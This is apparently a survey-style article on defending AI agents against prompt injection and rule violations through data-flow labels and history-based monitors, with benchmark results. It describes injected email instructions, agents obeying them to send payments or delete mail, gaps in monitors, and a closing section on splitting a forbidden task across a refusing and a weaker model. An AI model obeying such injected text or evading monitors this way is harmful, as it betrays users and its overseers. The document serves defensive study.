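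Meta applied the rule to an email assistant. The designer can let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, so that an attacker's text never reaches it, or keep private data away from it, so that an attacker has nothing to steal. The designer can also let it read everything but require a person to check each new email it writes, unless the recipient is trusted.

A system that removes one capability before the session starts doesn't need to record what the agent does. A history-based check can be less strict, starting the agent with all three capabilities and withdrawing outside communication only after the agent has read both private data and untrusted text. This takes two bits of memory, one for each kind of reading. Meta similarly allows an agent to browse the internet first and then open internal systems, provided that it permanently loses outside communication when it switches.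 The loss has to be permanent because the untrusted text is still in the agent's context, the material the model works from.

The history-based version permits more work, but neither version permits tasks that need all three capabilities without approval. A shop's agent that answers customers' emails about their orders has to read a stranger's message, look up a private record and send a reply, so a person must approve every answer. Meta acknowledged that the rule poorly suits agents that work in the background, where asking for approval is disruptive, and that people may give approval without reading the warning.

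Both versions also apply regardless of what the agent is sending, so once it has seen a stranger's email and the user's diary, it needs approval to send even a weather forecast. Data-flow tracking labels data and copies the labels to whatever the agent derives from it, so the check can depend on where each message's contents came from.

### Tracking data through an email task

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that summarises a user's project emails and sends the summary to her manager. Suppose the user is Dodd, her manager is Adams, and the three project emails are all addressed to both of them. One email is from an outsider and contains a hidden instruction to send the outsider Dodd's most recent private email.

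The system first labels each input with who may read it and whether it is trusted. For an email, the system can infer the permitted readers from the sender and recipients. It treats the text of every email as untrusted because anyone can write an email.

| Item | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Dodd's request | Anyone | Yes |
| Baker's email | Adams, Baker, Dodd | No |
| Cook's email | Adams, Cook, Dodd | No |
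| Outsider's email | Adams, Dodd, the outsider | No |
| Summary of the three emails | Adams, Dodd | No |

When the agent combines several items, the result gets a label derived from theirs. Only people who may read every item may read the result, and the result is trusted only if every item was. Only Adams and Dodd are on the reader lists of all three emails, so only they may read the summary.

Finally, the system checks each tool call before it runs. If the call sends data, the system compares the recipients with the data's list of permitted readers. Adams is on the summary's list, so the agent may send him the summary. If the agent obeys the hidden instruction, the check blocks the call, because the outsider isn't on the list for Dodd's private email.

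A separate rule covers actions such as payments. The agent may take them only if it decided to do so without having read anything untrusted, so a stranger's email can't cause a payment. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) allows a call that sends data if it passes either test. Dodd can therefore tell her agent to send a private file to someone who isn't on the file's list, as long as no untrusted text could have influenced the decision.

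These checks limit where information can go, but they don't guarantee that it is accurate. The outsider's email could still cause the agent to write a misleading summary, and the system would allow the agent to send that summary to Adams.

### How labels build up

Conventional software copies data through visible instructions, so a tracker can follow each value. A language model processes everything in its context together, and any part of it may influence any word of the output, so it is safest to assume that whatever the model writes carries the combined label of everything it has read.

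This soon restricts the agent to very few actions. Suppose Dodd first asks about a message that the personnel office sent only to her. Dodd is now the only person allowed to read everything in the agent's context, so the agent can't send Adams the project summary, even if the summary contains nothing from the personnel office.

Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in four simulated settings, with attacks that researchers can insert into the data. They tested an ordinary GPT-4o agent, first without checks and then with labels and checks. They also tested FIDES, their own design, which tries to prevent labels from building up. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

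| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack, a workplace messaging service | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The ordinary agent's average across the settings fell from 84 to 42 per cent when the checks were on. FIDES recovered some of the loss, averaging 50 per cent. It did worse than the ordinary agent on travel tasks, many of which use tools that the policy allows even after the agent has read untrusted text.

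### FIDES: keeping text out of the agent's sight

FIDES stores untrusted text in memory and gives the planning model only a placeholder. For Dodd's task, the planning model fetches the three emails and receives placeholders for their text. It passes these to an isolated model, which writes the summary, and gets back another placeholder. It then calls the message service to send the summary to Adams. The outsider's instruction reaches only the isolated model, which has no tools and so can't send anything.

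The checks cut the number of successful attacks from 152 to zero against the ordinary agent, and from 21 to zero against FIDES, which may choose to open a placeholder and read the text. Both zeros exclude a few cases that Costa and colleagues thought the benchmark had misjudged. In some of those cases, the attacker had changed the wording of a message without breaking the policy.

The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't test the labelling. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack would appear. A company that labels its own data doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

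Some tasks require the planner to receive information from the hidden text. If Dodd asks for a calendar entry whenever an email proposes a meeting, the planner must receive an answer about whether each email proposes one. FIDES can restrict the isolated model to answering yes or no, and a policy can accept this answer as safe because a single bit is too small to hold an instruction.

But if a policy lets yes/no answers about private data leave the system, 34 of them are enough to reveal any ten-digit telephone number. In FIDES, combining the labels of two yes/no answers produces another yes/no label, so the labels don't record how many answers the system has released. Limiting the total would require a running count, much like a privacy budget.

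Other tasks require the agent to follow instructions in untrusted text. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to open a file, such as a bill, and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks the resulting payment, as its designers intended. About 44 per cent of the banking tasks depend on what the agent reads along the way, compared with 5 per cent of the office tasks.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan in advance

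CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also uses an isolated model. Its planner turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any outside data. For Dodd, the program would fetch three emails, have the isolated model summarise them and send the result to Adams. Text in an email can change the summary, but it can't add a step to the program.

According to Kolluri and colleagues, a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES lets the planner read the hidden text and then places it under tighter restrictions. A fixed plan can't handle a request to complete whatever is on today's to-do list, because the plan is written before the list is read.

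*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against attacks that a program repeatedly rewrote, based only on whether earlier versions had worked. PIGuard is a filter that tries to recognise injected text, so it has to recognise each new wording. It stopped all of the benchmark's original attacks on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but let through 28 per cent of the rewritten ones. Some defences still gave protection, especially those that restrict what the agent may do, and Ma and colleagues place CaMeL in this group. But most of the ten either let attacks through or prevented a lot of useful work.

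Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user relied on the text to specify the action, as with the to-do list. People often delegate this way, so the requests that are hardest to plan in advance also most need protection.

### RTBAS: ignoring what the agent doesn't need

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) handles the build-up of labels differently. Before each step, a screening program predicts which parts of the agent's context the step needs. The system combines the labels of only those parts, then hides anything with a more restrictive label before the model continues. In Dodd's case, the program would pick out the three project emails, and the system would hide the message from the personnel office, so the agent could send Adams the summary.

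A screening mistake can't leak data, because the model never receives the parts that the system has hidden. But a mistake may leave the agent without information it needs, or make the system request unnecessary approval. Zhong and colleagues built two versions of the screening program. One uses a second language model to identify which parts matter, and the other estimates this from attention scores, which measure how strongly each piece of input influences a model's output.

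On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. Under attack, it completed fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, by less than 1 per cent for the version with the second model and 3 per cent for the attention version. The gaps were larger without attacks, at 10 and 7.4 per cent, because attacks also disrupt the unprotected agent's work. On the Slack tasks, many of which involve acting on text from untrusted websites, the two versions completed only 22 and 33 per cent. RTBAS skipped forbidden calls in these tests, so it might have completed more tasks if it had asked the user to approve them.

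Zhong and colleagues tested approvals separately, on 37 shopping, payment and flight-booking tasks. A system that asked the user to approve every tool call asked unnecessarily in 11 tasks. RTBAS asked unnecessarily in 3 tasks when it used the second model and in 6 when it used attention scores. In 4 tasks, both versions hid private information when they should have asked to use it.

The extra screening roughly doubled the time and cost of the banking tasks. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes such overhead as a serious obstacle for agents that have to respond quickly.

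### Agents that plan around the rules

In the 2025 designs, the planner isn't given the policy, so it may open a stranger's email unnecessarily and lose permission to take the next step. Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA, an extension of FIDES that gives the planner each tool's requirements and the data's labels. Before opening hidden text, the planner must give a reason and list the calls it will make afterwards.

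They also argued that earlier comparisons were unfair to data-flow tracking. An unprotected agent completes more tasks, but a careful company would make a person approve each of the agent's important actions. They therefore counted approvals as well as completed tasks. The table shows their AgentDojo results with GPT-5. The last column is the total number of approvals across all completed tasks.

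| Agent | Tasks completed without approval (%) | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals (%) | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, with approval for every important action | 35.1 | 72.3 | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 43.4 | 72.3 | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1 | 78.9 | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7 | 80.0 | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA completed more tasks without human approval than the ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals. With the older GPT-4o, it completed 42.5 per cent of tasks without approval, compared with 50.3 per cent for FIDES. The benefit seems to depend on the model's ability to plan around restrictions, so data-flow tracking should block less useful work as models improve. With GPT-4o, a banking task also cost more with PRUDENTIA, at 3.9 cents, than with FIDES (1.5 cents) or with labels and checks alone (0.4 cents).

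A system can also help the agent by explaining why it refused a call. The system in *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's work as a database, and each rule specifies which records may contribute to a tool call. For example, when a user asks to buy the same shirt again, the product number must come from the user's own order history. If an advertisement persuades the agent to try to buy something else, the system blocks the purchase and tells the agent where to find the right number.

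Across four benchmarks, this reduced attack success rates from 30–74 per cent to 0.2–14 per cent, and agents completed up to 12.7 per cent more tasks. But the rules were specific to each task. Summers and colleagues wrote some by hand, had a language model draft the rest, and checked the drafts. A company whose staff can ask an agent for anything would have to write such rules as requests arrive.

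### Leaks through decisions

A label stays attached to data that the agent copies, summarises or translates, but it may not carry over to a decision that the data influenced, such as the scheduling assistant choosing a later time because of Dodd's interview.

Costa and colleagues said that FIDES doesn't prevent leaks built from permitted tool calls. It guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers the direct movement of data but not what someone can infer from which calls the agent makes or in what order. They thought a stronger guarantee would be too restrictive, because it would forbid nearly every outwardly visible action after the agent had read a secret. Pandey and colleagues' proof about purpose rules shows why a better single-run tracker would still have to either allow some of these leaks or restrict the agent too much.

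The same problem affects trust labels. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) emphasises that untrusted data can influence an agent to behave unsafely even when the agent copies none of it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tests NeuroTaint, a tracker designed to follow this influence through an agent's decisions.

An agent can also disclose information by leaving a record unchanged. If it deletes false records from a shared page but refuses to delete the true ones, anyone who can see the changes learns which records are true. Shim and colleagues built FLOWSEAL to catch disclosures like this. It labels private records by owner and intercepts every attempt to write or share something, regardless of how the agent interprets the action. When necessary, a separate model compares the proposed change with the protected records. This model doesn't see the agent's conversation, so someone who has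 misled the agent can't use that conversation to mislead it too.

In a test with working Gmail and Notion accounts, leaks through omission fell from 34.7 per cent with a defence that relied on a model to recognise privacy violations to zero with FLOWSEAL. Across all of Shim and colleagues' tests of FLOWSEAL, between 0 and 3.3 per cent of private items leaked, and the agent completed 72.4 per cent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9 per cent for the best alternative. The leak rates apply only to the attacks tested, which did not include prompt injection, and the final comparison still depends on a model's judgement.

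### Who sets the labels and approves exceptions?

All these systems, like multilevel databases, depend on someone labelling the data correctly. In their own tests, Zhong and colleagues found that RTBAS didn't track an injected instruction because it had labelled the surrounding text, supposedly written by the user, as trusted.

Data can also lose its label when tools are combined, even if each tool works as intended. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, one tool is allowed to send private messages, and another retrieves sent messages and labels them public. An agent can send the user a private note, read it back as public and then pass it to anyone. The designer therefore has to check that every tool that stores data also keeps the data's label.

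Even with correct labels, the system can't decide every case. Costa and colleagues inferred an email's readers from its sender and recipients, but the sender may have shared it more widely, so the system will block some harmless messages that a person then has to approve. When these requests are frequent, people approve them without thinking, so designers try to ask for approval less often.

PRUDENTIA can ask the user to approve untrusted data instead of individual calls. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each task. But a user who overlooks a malicious item on the list has authorised that too. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer the same shortcut for releasing private data, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who will receive it and why.

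One approval can also lead to another. Suppose Dodd approves the email with the ten jobs, and one job tells the agent to treat an attached file as trusted. The attacker's text has then determined what the system trusts. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models agents as programs in a small formal language, proposes a rule to prevent this. The system marks all approved data, along with anything derived from it, and refuses to approve marked data.

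## Can rules over an AI agent's whole history be written and enforced?

Data-flow tracking handles rules about where information may go. Companies also have rules about what must happen before an agent acts, or how much it may do in total. For example, a shop might let its support agent refund an order only after a manager has approved that refund in the same session, and only up to 200 dollars per session. A refund call alone doesn't show whether a manager approved it or how much the agent has already refunded.

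A per-access check could limit each refund to 100 dollars. It could also require a field in the call stating that a manager approved the refund, but the agent fills in that field itself. The table compares the per-refund limit with the shop's actual rule as the agent requests a series of 80-dollar refunds.

| Step | Limit of 100 dollars per refund | The shop's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agent requests a refund for order 1 | Allow | Refuse, because nobody has approved it |
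| Manager approves refunds for orders 1, 2 and 3 | No effect | Record the approvals |
| Agent requests a refund for order 1 | Allow | Allow (total 80) |
| Agent requests a refund for order 2 | Allow | Allow (total 160) |
| Agent requests a refund for order 3 | Allow | Refuse, because the total would be 240 |

The limit on each refund allows all four, so the agent pays out 320 dollars and refunds order 1 twice. To enforce the shop's rule, a check has to keep a record of which refunds the manager has approved and how much the agent has paid out. A security automaton could easily store both. The harder tasks are writing such rules for agents whose steps differ from task to task and recording every event the rules mention.

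### FORGE: following what influenced an action

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that records agents' work as a graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a point in the graph, with an arrow to every later event it may have influenced. When a model writes a reply, FORGE draws an arrow from every message in the model's input to that reply.

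FORGE's policies are in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. The shop's approval rule could look like this, where ":-" means "if":

```
Influenced(a, e) :- DependsOn(a, e).
Influenced(a, e) :- DependsOn(a, m), Influenced(m, e).
Approved(a, order) :- Influenced(a, e), Approval(e, order).
Deny(a) :- Refund(a, order), not Approved(a, order).
```

The first two lines define influence. Event e influenced action a if an arrow runs from e to a, or if e influenced another event m that has an arrow to a. The second line refers to itself, so it can follow a chain of any length. The last two lines deny a refund unless the chain leading to it includes an approval for that order. The agent could still refund an approved order twice, so the shop would need another rule to prevent a second refund.

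The chain can pass from one agent to another. If one agent reads the payroll file and asks a second to email a supplier, the email depends on the request and the request depends on the file. A rule against sending payroll data outside the company therefore covers the second agent, even though it never opened the file. The graph also distinguishes events that influenced an action from events that only came before it. When two agents serve different customers at the same time, a chronological log may list the first agent's approval just before the second agent's refund, but no chain of arrows in the graph connects them.

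FORGE checks each action before it takes effect:

- It intercepts the action and waits until the graph includes everything that led to it.
- It collects the facts about the call, the verified identity of whoever the agent is working for, and the relevant part of the graph.
- It works out whether the policy implies "allow" or "deny". A denial overrides a permission, and if neither follows, FORGE applies a default that the operator has chosen.
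- If it blocks the action, it tells the agent why, so that the agent can correct the problem and try again.

The guarantee holds only if FORGE checks every action the agent takes and the graph records every event and dependency that the policy relies on. For example, an agent could bypass FORGE if its code opened its own network connection.

### FORGE's results

Palumbo and colleagues tested an approval rule on MALADE, a system in which five agents assess whether a type of drug affects a health outcome. One agent fetches drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration, and the rule requires each new session of that agent to get its own approval first. When the rule was only in the agents' instructions, they made 40 unauthorised requests over 15 trials. In 15 trials with FORGE, no unauthorised request got through. The agents reached the right answer in all 30 trials. FORGE raised the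 average time from 59 to 67 seconds and the average cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents. However, the approval came from a tool that the agents could call repeatedly until it gave approval. The test therefore shows that FORGE can enforce an order of steps, but not that this approval protected anything.

FORGE can also add up quantities. In a demonstration with the coding assistant Copilot Chat, one rule totals the lines of code the agent has changed without a successful security scan and blocks further edits once the total exceeds 1,000. The shop could cap its refunds the same way.

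The largest test used τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer asks an airline's or a shop's agent to make bookings, changes and returns. Each business has hundreds of lines of rules. Three leading models attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times each, with and without FORGE, and had the rules in their instructions in both conditions. The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed.

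| | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, average over all trials | 74.7 | 81.5 |
| Airline, successful in all four trials | 58.0 | 67.3 |
| Retail, average over all trials | 86.3 | 87.4 |
| Retail, successful in all four trials | 71.9 | 74.6 |

Blocking an action can help an agent complete its task because a forbidden change often leaves the airline's database in the wrong state, which the benchmark counts as a failure. The airline results support this explanation. FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 combinations of task and model, and in those the success rate rose from 38.6 to 69.7 per cent. In the other 117, it was 84.8 per cent with or without FORGE. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on airline tasks with FORGE. Airline tasks took about 5 per cent longer on average, retail tasks took about the same time, and model costs rose by 2 to 4 per cent.

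Task completion is an imperfect measure of compliance. In 17 of the retail trials without FORGE, an agent looked up products before confirming the customer's identity, which the shop's rules forbid. The benchmark gave 13 of those trials full marks because the final database was correct.

Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to enforce two policies against prompt injection on AgentDojo. One, taken from FIDES, blocks important actions once the agent's context contains untrusted text. The other checks each action separately and can permit a message or payment if its destination came from the user's request or a trusted record. Every row below also includes a simple defence that comes with the benchmark, which shows the agent the user's request again after each batch of tool results.

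| Policy | Successful attacks (%) | Tasks completed when not under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 83.7 |
| FIDES rules | 0.6 | 33.2 |
| Rules about each action and its arguments | 0.9 | 62.5 |

With the same engine and recorded history, the second policy stopped almost as many attacks as the first and allowed nearly twice as much work.

### Sapien: a policy for each task

An airline can write one policy for its booking agent, but a personal assistant does too many kinds of task for one policy to fit. It should be able to send money when the user asks it to refund someone, but not when the user only asks for a summary of their inbox. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a model write a new policy for every task. The model is given only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so hidden instructions in an email or web page can't influence the initial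 policy.

A Sapien policy is a pattern of permitted tool calls, with conditions on their arguments, and Sapien refuses any call that doesn't fit the pattern. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the pattern is to list the invoices and then make one payment, to Acme, for an amount that appears in the list. This prevents the agent from paying before it has read the invoices, paying another company, or inventing an amount. Patterns can also include choices, repetition, and separate jobs whose steps the agent may interleave.

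The monitor stores the agent's position in the pattern and the results of earlier calls that later conditions refer to. This lets it catch steps in the wrong order, a second payment when the task needs only one, and actions that don't match what the agent has read. The conditions are short Python functions, so a policy could also add up earlier amounts. It could only do so within one task, because each user request gets its own policy.

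Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies against the worst case, an attacker who fully controls the agent, by checking whether each policy permitted any series of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. For comparison, they had a model list the tools each task needed and let the agent use those tools in any way. Besides AgentDojo, they used Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks with more than 600 tools. The Toolathlon figures below are for one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the AgentDojo ranges cover four models.

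| Benchmark | Attacks ruled out by the tool list (%) | Attacks ruled out by Sapien (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks | 82.7 to 86.8 | 93.2 to 95.2 |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks | 32.4 | 64.6 |

The difference is larger on Toolathlon because its attacks misuse tools that the task itself requires. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from memory, because the tool list also lacks conditions on arguments. A policy with such conditions and no memory might have achieved part of the improvement.

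With Sapien, agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than unguarded agents, depending on the model. When each of the four models ran 20 Toolathlon tasks, they completed 43 of the 80 with Sapien and 45 without a policy. The main drawback is the time it takes to write policies. An average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien and 12 to 62 seconds without it. On the longer Toolathlon tasks, the average rose from 548 to 679 seconds.

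### NOMOS: turning a written policy into gates

Many businesses already have written rules for their staff. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) converts such a document into gates, small checks attached to particular tools. A language model proposes the rules once, and an ordinary program then tests whether they can work. The gates run without a model, and each decision takes about three millionths of a second.

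NOMOS keeps a set of facts taken from tool results and the user's messages. It ignores the agent's claims, so an agent can't satisfy a rule by asserting that the customer has agreed. Each confirmation covers only one attempted change. In one run, a customer confirmed a booking, the booking call failed because of a formatting error, and the agent retried without asking again. NOMOS blocked the second attempt. FORGE's airline policy is looser because it accepts a confirmation from any earlier point in the conversation and doesn't tie it to a particular reservation. FORGE's language can express the stricter rule, so the difference comes from how the policy was written.

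Each gate decides on one call but uses facts from earlier steps, which makes it a history-based check. It can catch a second change that relies on a single "yes", a change to a retail order before the customer has proved their identity, or a payment to someone the user has not mentioned and who does not appear in the account's history. However, the banking rules do not keep a running total. In one test, an agent using Llama-3.3-70B obeyed an injected instruction and sent four payments of 10,000 dollars to a known payee, although the user had only asked a question. NOMOS allowed all four because each payment satisfied the rules.

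Yu and colleagues also used τ²-Bench with a small open model and measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules. The table gives percentages.

| | Without NOMOS | With NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Airline changes that broke a rule | 66.3 | 2.6 |
| Airline tasks completed | 39.2 | 47.6 |
| Retail changes that broke a rule | 30.8 | 6.9 |
| Retail tasks completed | 52.4 | 50.2 |

Part of the airline improvement comes from the agent making fewer changes, 116 instead of 353. But the share of airline runs that completed the task without breaking any measured rule rose from 32.4 to 47.6 per cent, so NOMOS did not improve the results only by stopping the agent from working. The violation rates without NOMOS also depend on how one reads the confirmation rule. If one "yes" may cover several announced changes, they fall to 36.8 per cent for the airline and 13.6 per cent for the shop.

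The figures don't show whether FORGE or NOMOS is better, because the two systems were tested with different models. Yu and colleagues quote a much larger improvement for FORGE, from 58 to 98 per cent, but that result covers only six selected tasks and dates from when the system was called PCAS.

Preparing the airline policy took 40 calls to a model. After that, an average conversation took 21.3 seconds with NOMOS and 20.1 without it. The drop in completed tasks varied widely. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, NOMOS reduced successful attacks from 46.5 per cent to zero, and completed tasks fell from 79.2 to 70.8 per cent. On the Slack tasks, it reduced successful attacks from 70.5 per cent to zero, but completed tasks fell from 90.5 to 14.3 per cent. Slack users often ask an agent to act on a link or channel that it finds in a message, and the gates can't distinguish this from an attack.

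### Which gates are right?

A set of rules can improve overall results even if one of them is nearly always wrong. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four simple gates for the airline tasks and tested them with GPT-4o-mini. With the gates, the share of tasks completed rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent over 250 runs in each condition, and from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent in a repeat with 750. They then checked every blocked call against the benchmark's solution to the task, and counted the block as correct if the solution didn't include that call. The table includes a fifth gate, for basic economy tickets, that they left out of the main test.

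| What the gate checks | Calls blocked | Correct blocks | Share correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a booking is eligible for cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100 |
| Whether the agent has read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78 |
| Baggage allowances | 42 | 2 | 5 |
| Limits on basic economy tickets | 18 | 15 | 83 |
| Changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100 |

Four of the gates together raised the success rate. The cancellation gate accounted for almost all of the gain, and it was the only gate whose removal made the agent less successful. The baggage gate was also among the four, although it was wrong 40 times out of 42. Only one of the five rules, the one about reading records, depends on what the agent did earlier in the session, and it wrongly blocked 20 calls. The other four compare the proposed call with the airline's current data.

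This audit measures false alarms but not missed violations. It may also overstate the gates' accuracy, because blocking a permitted call would count as correct if the call is not in the benchmark's solution.

A correct block doesn't guarantee that the agent recovers. On one task, the gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five attempts. Gates that suit one model can also worsen another's results. With GPT-5.2, the same four gates raised the success rate from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but results worsened on three tasks where they blocked calls. When Reddy and colleagues wrote gates for retail tools that already enforced most of the shop's rules, successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64. The drop could be due to chance, but they traced most of it to a programming error that blocked corrected requests.

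### Errors in machine-written policies

The gates in that study were hand-written. Models reduce the work of writing rules, but they also make mistakes, which a monitor then enforces exactly. Yu and colleagues found defects in 29 of the 79 rules their model proposed for the airline and 7 of the 53 it proposed for the shop. In a separate test with all checks on proposed rules switched off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules that NOMOS would have enforced could not work.

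The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had done so, including the two tools that confirm identity, so the agent could not have helped any customer. A program can detect this error without understanding the policy, by checking whether a rule blocks the only tools that could satisfy it. A larger commercial model also produced rules that could never work, so such checks are still needed with a better model.

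Other rules work as programmed but misstate the policy. A telephone company's policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model produced a rule that forbade requesting payment for overdue bills. To find such errors, Yu and colleagues replay the rules over recordings of an unguarded agent. The payment rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

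Rules that are too loose are harder to notice because nothing appears to go wrong. In one set of rules for Slack, a rule checked for unknown names in a field called "recipient", but several of the tools had no such field, so the rule never blocked them. Attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 runs. Correcting the rule stopped all of these attacks, but it also cut the share of tasks completed from 57 to 14 per cent.

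People can make the same mistakes. The airline policy bars customers from modifying basic economy flights but lets them pay for a better cabin on the same flights. Both the model's rule and the hand-written rule that Yu and colleagues used to measure violations blocked these upgrades, so comparing the two sets of rules could not have revealed the error.

Sapien's policies can also be too loose or too strict. One let the agent change a particular scheduled payment but didn't limit who could receive the money. Another required a hotel's name to match "London Luxury Hotel" when the database listed it as "London Luxury". Sapien blocked a call in 20 of the AgentDojo runs, and 11 of those runs failed.

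### Must someone foresee the dangerous combination?

The main objection to all these systems is that they can enforce only the rules they have. If the shop's manager doesn't think to forbid double refunds, the agent can pay twice for every approved order. Nobody can examine every combination in advance. Toolathlon's 600 tools form more than 350,000 ordered pairs, and longer series and different arguments add more combinations.

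A budget needs less foresight because it applies however the agent reaches the total. A limit of 10,000 dollars per session would have stopped the Llama agent after its first payment, even if nobody had thought of instalments. But someone must choose what to count. A limit on money would not have helped in other NOMOS tests, where agents obeying injected instructions deleted 37 of their users' emails. The gate allowed the deletions because it checked only that the user had asked for some kind of change. The number is also open to the criticism that people made of the army's five-record rule. Palumbo and colleagues chose their limit of 1,000 unscanned lines for a demonstration and say that larger projects would need a different one.

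Another option is to refuse whatever the policy doesn't expressly permit. NOMOS favours rules that require a fact, such as a confirmation, because a missing fact then blocks the call. Reddy and colleagues, by contrast, let the call go ahead if a gate crashes, which avoids extra false alarms but leaves the agent unguarded. Refusing unlisted tools does little against combinations of listed ones, which is why the tool list ruled out only a third of the attacks on Toolathlon. Sapien instead refuses any series of calls that isn't listed.

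A model writing a policy for a single task has to cover the legitimate ways of doing that task, rather than list dangerous combinations. That seems easier, because the user has just described the task, and a policy that is too strict results in blocked work instead of an unnoticed leak. Sapien's results support this, since its policies ruled out twice as many Toolathlon attacks as the tool list and prevented few tasks from being completed.

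The reply is weaker when the user doesn't specify the details. A request to "handle my inbox" produces a policy that permits almost any email action. If the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list on a web page, Sapien writes the rest of the policy from the page after the agent fetches it. Anyone who can edit the page can therefore add permitted tasks.

Even a writer who foresaw every dangerous series of calls would miss some attacks. Sapien's policies did not rule out every Toolathlon attack, and Tiffany and colleagues attributed 84 per cent of the remaining ones to questions of meaning that fixed rules can't decide. In one of their test scenarios, a user wants a summary of job interview feedback, and the attacker wants the agent to report a rejected candidate as a "strong hire". The agent can do this while reading the right files and writing the right summary file, in the right order.

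## What happens when the steps are spread over requests, accounts or agents?

A history-based check can only use the steps in its own record. Sapien's record covers one user request, and the shop's refund limit covers one session. Anyone who can split their steps across several records can obey the rule in each and still break it overall. US banking law deals with the same problem in cash deposits.

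### Cash deposits below the reporting threshold

US banks must report cash transactions of more than 10,000 dollars. Under eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than 10,000 dollars in one business day. Otherwise, a customer with 12,000 dollars could avoid a report by making two deposits of 6,000. All of a bank's domestic branches count as a single bank. Under the GPO (2013) edition of the regulations, deposits made at night or over a weekend count towards the next business day, so 6,000 dollars deposited on Saturday and 6,000 on Sunday count as 12,000 on Monday.

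To apply this rule, a bank needs a running total for each customer that all its branches share and that resets every business day. The total doesn't catch two deposits of 6,000 dollars made on Monday and Tuesday, or on the same day at different banks. For these cases the law relies on a federal statute, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, which makes it a crime to cause a bank to fail to file a report, or to try to, in order to evade the reporting rules. According to FindLaw's text of the statute, the maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender was also breaking another federal law or if the offence was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than 100,000 dollars in a year.

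A shopkeeper who deposits 6,000 dollars of takings every day commits no offence, because the crime of splitting deposits depends on the customer's purpose. A bank's computer can add up deposits, but establishing the purpose takes an investigation, usually after the money has moved, so the law deters splitting without preventing it.

Even adding up the transactions requires the bank to know which ones belong together. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers the rules, has had to issue guidance on businesses with a common owner. An earlier ruling concerned a person who owned three companies, each with its own tax number and accounts, and regularly used money from one to pay the others' expenses. The regulation's test is whether the transactions are by or for the same person, even if the companies are three customers on paper.

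### Splitting a task for AI models

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many also run a separate monitor that reads what users ask and what the model does. In task splitting, also called a decomposition attack, someone divides a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless.

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), an early demonstration, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt paired a capable model that refuses malicious requests with a weaker one that is easier to misuse. They gave the capable model only the difficult but harmless part of each task. In one test, the goal was a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 43 per cent of 300 cases, while neither managed more than about 3 per cent alone. The gain was smaller for Mistral 7B, another weak model, which succeeded in 24 per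 cent of cases alone and 50 per cent with Claude's help. GPT-4 judged the results, so the exact figures are less certain than the size of the difference.

Claude didn't produce anything malicious in these combinations, so neither better refusals nor a complete log of its conversations would have helped. The other model produced the malicious part, and an attacker can run a model like Llama on their own computer, where no company sees the requests.

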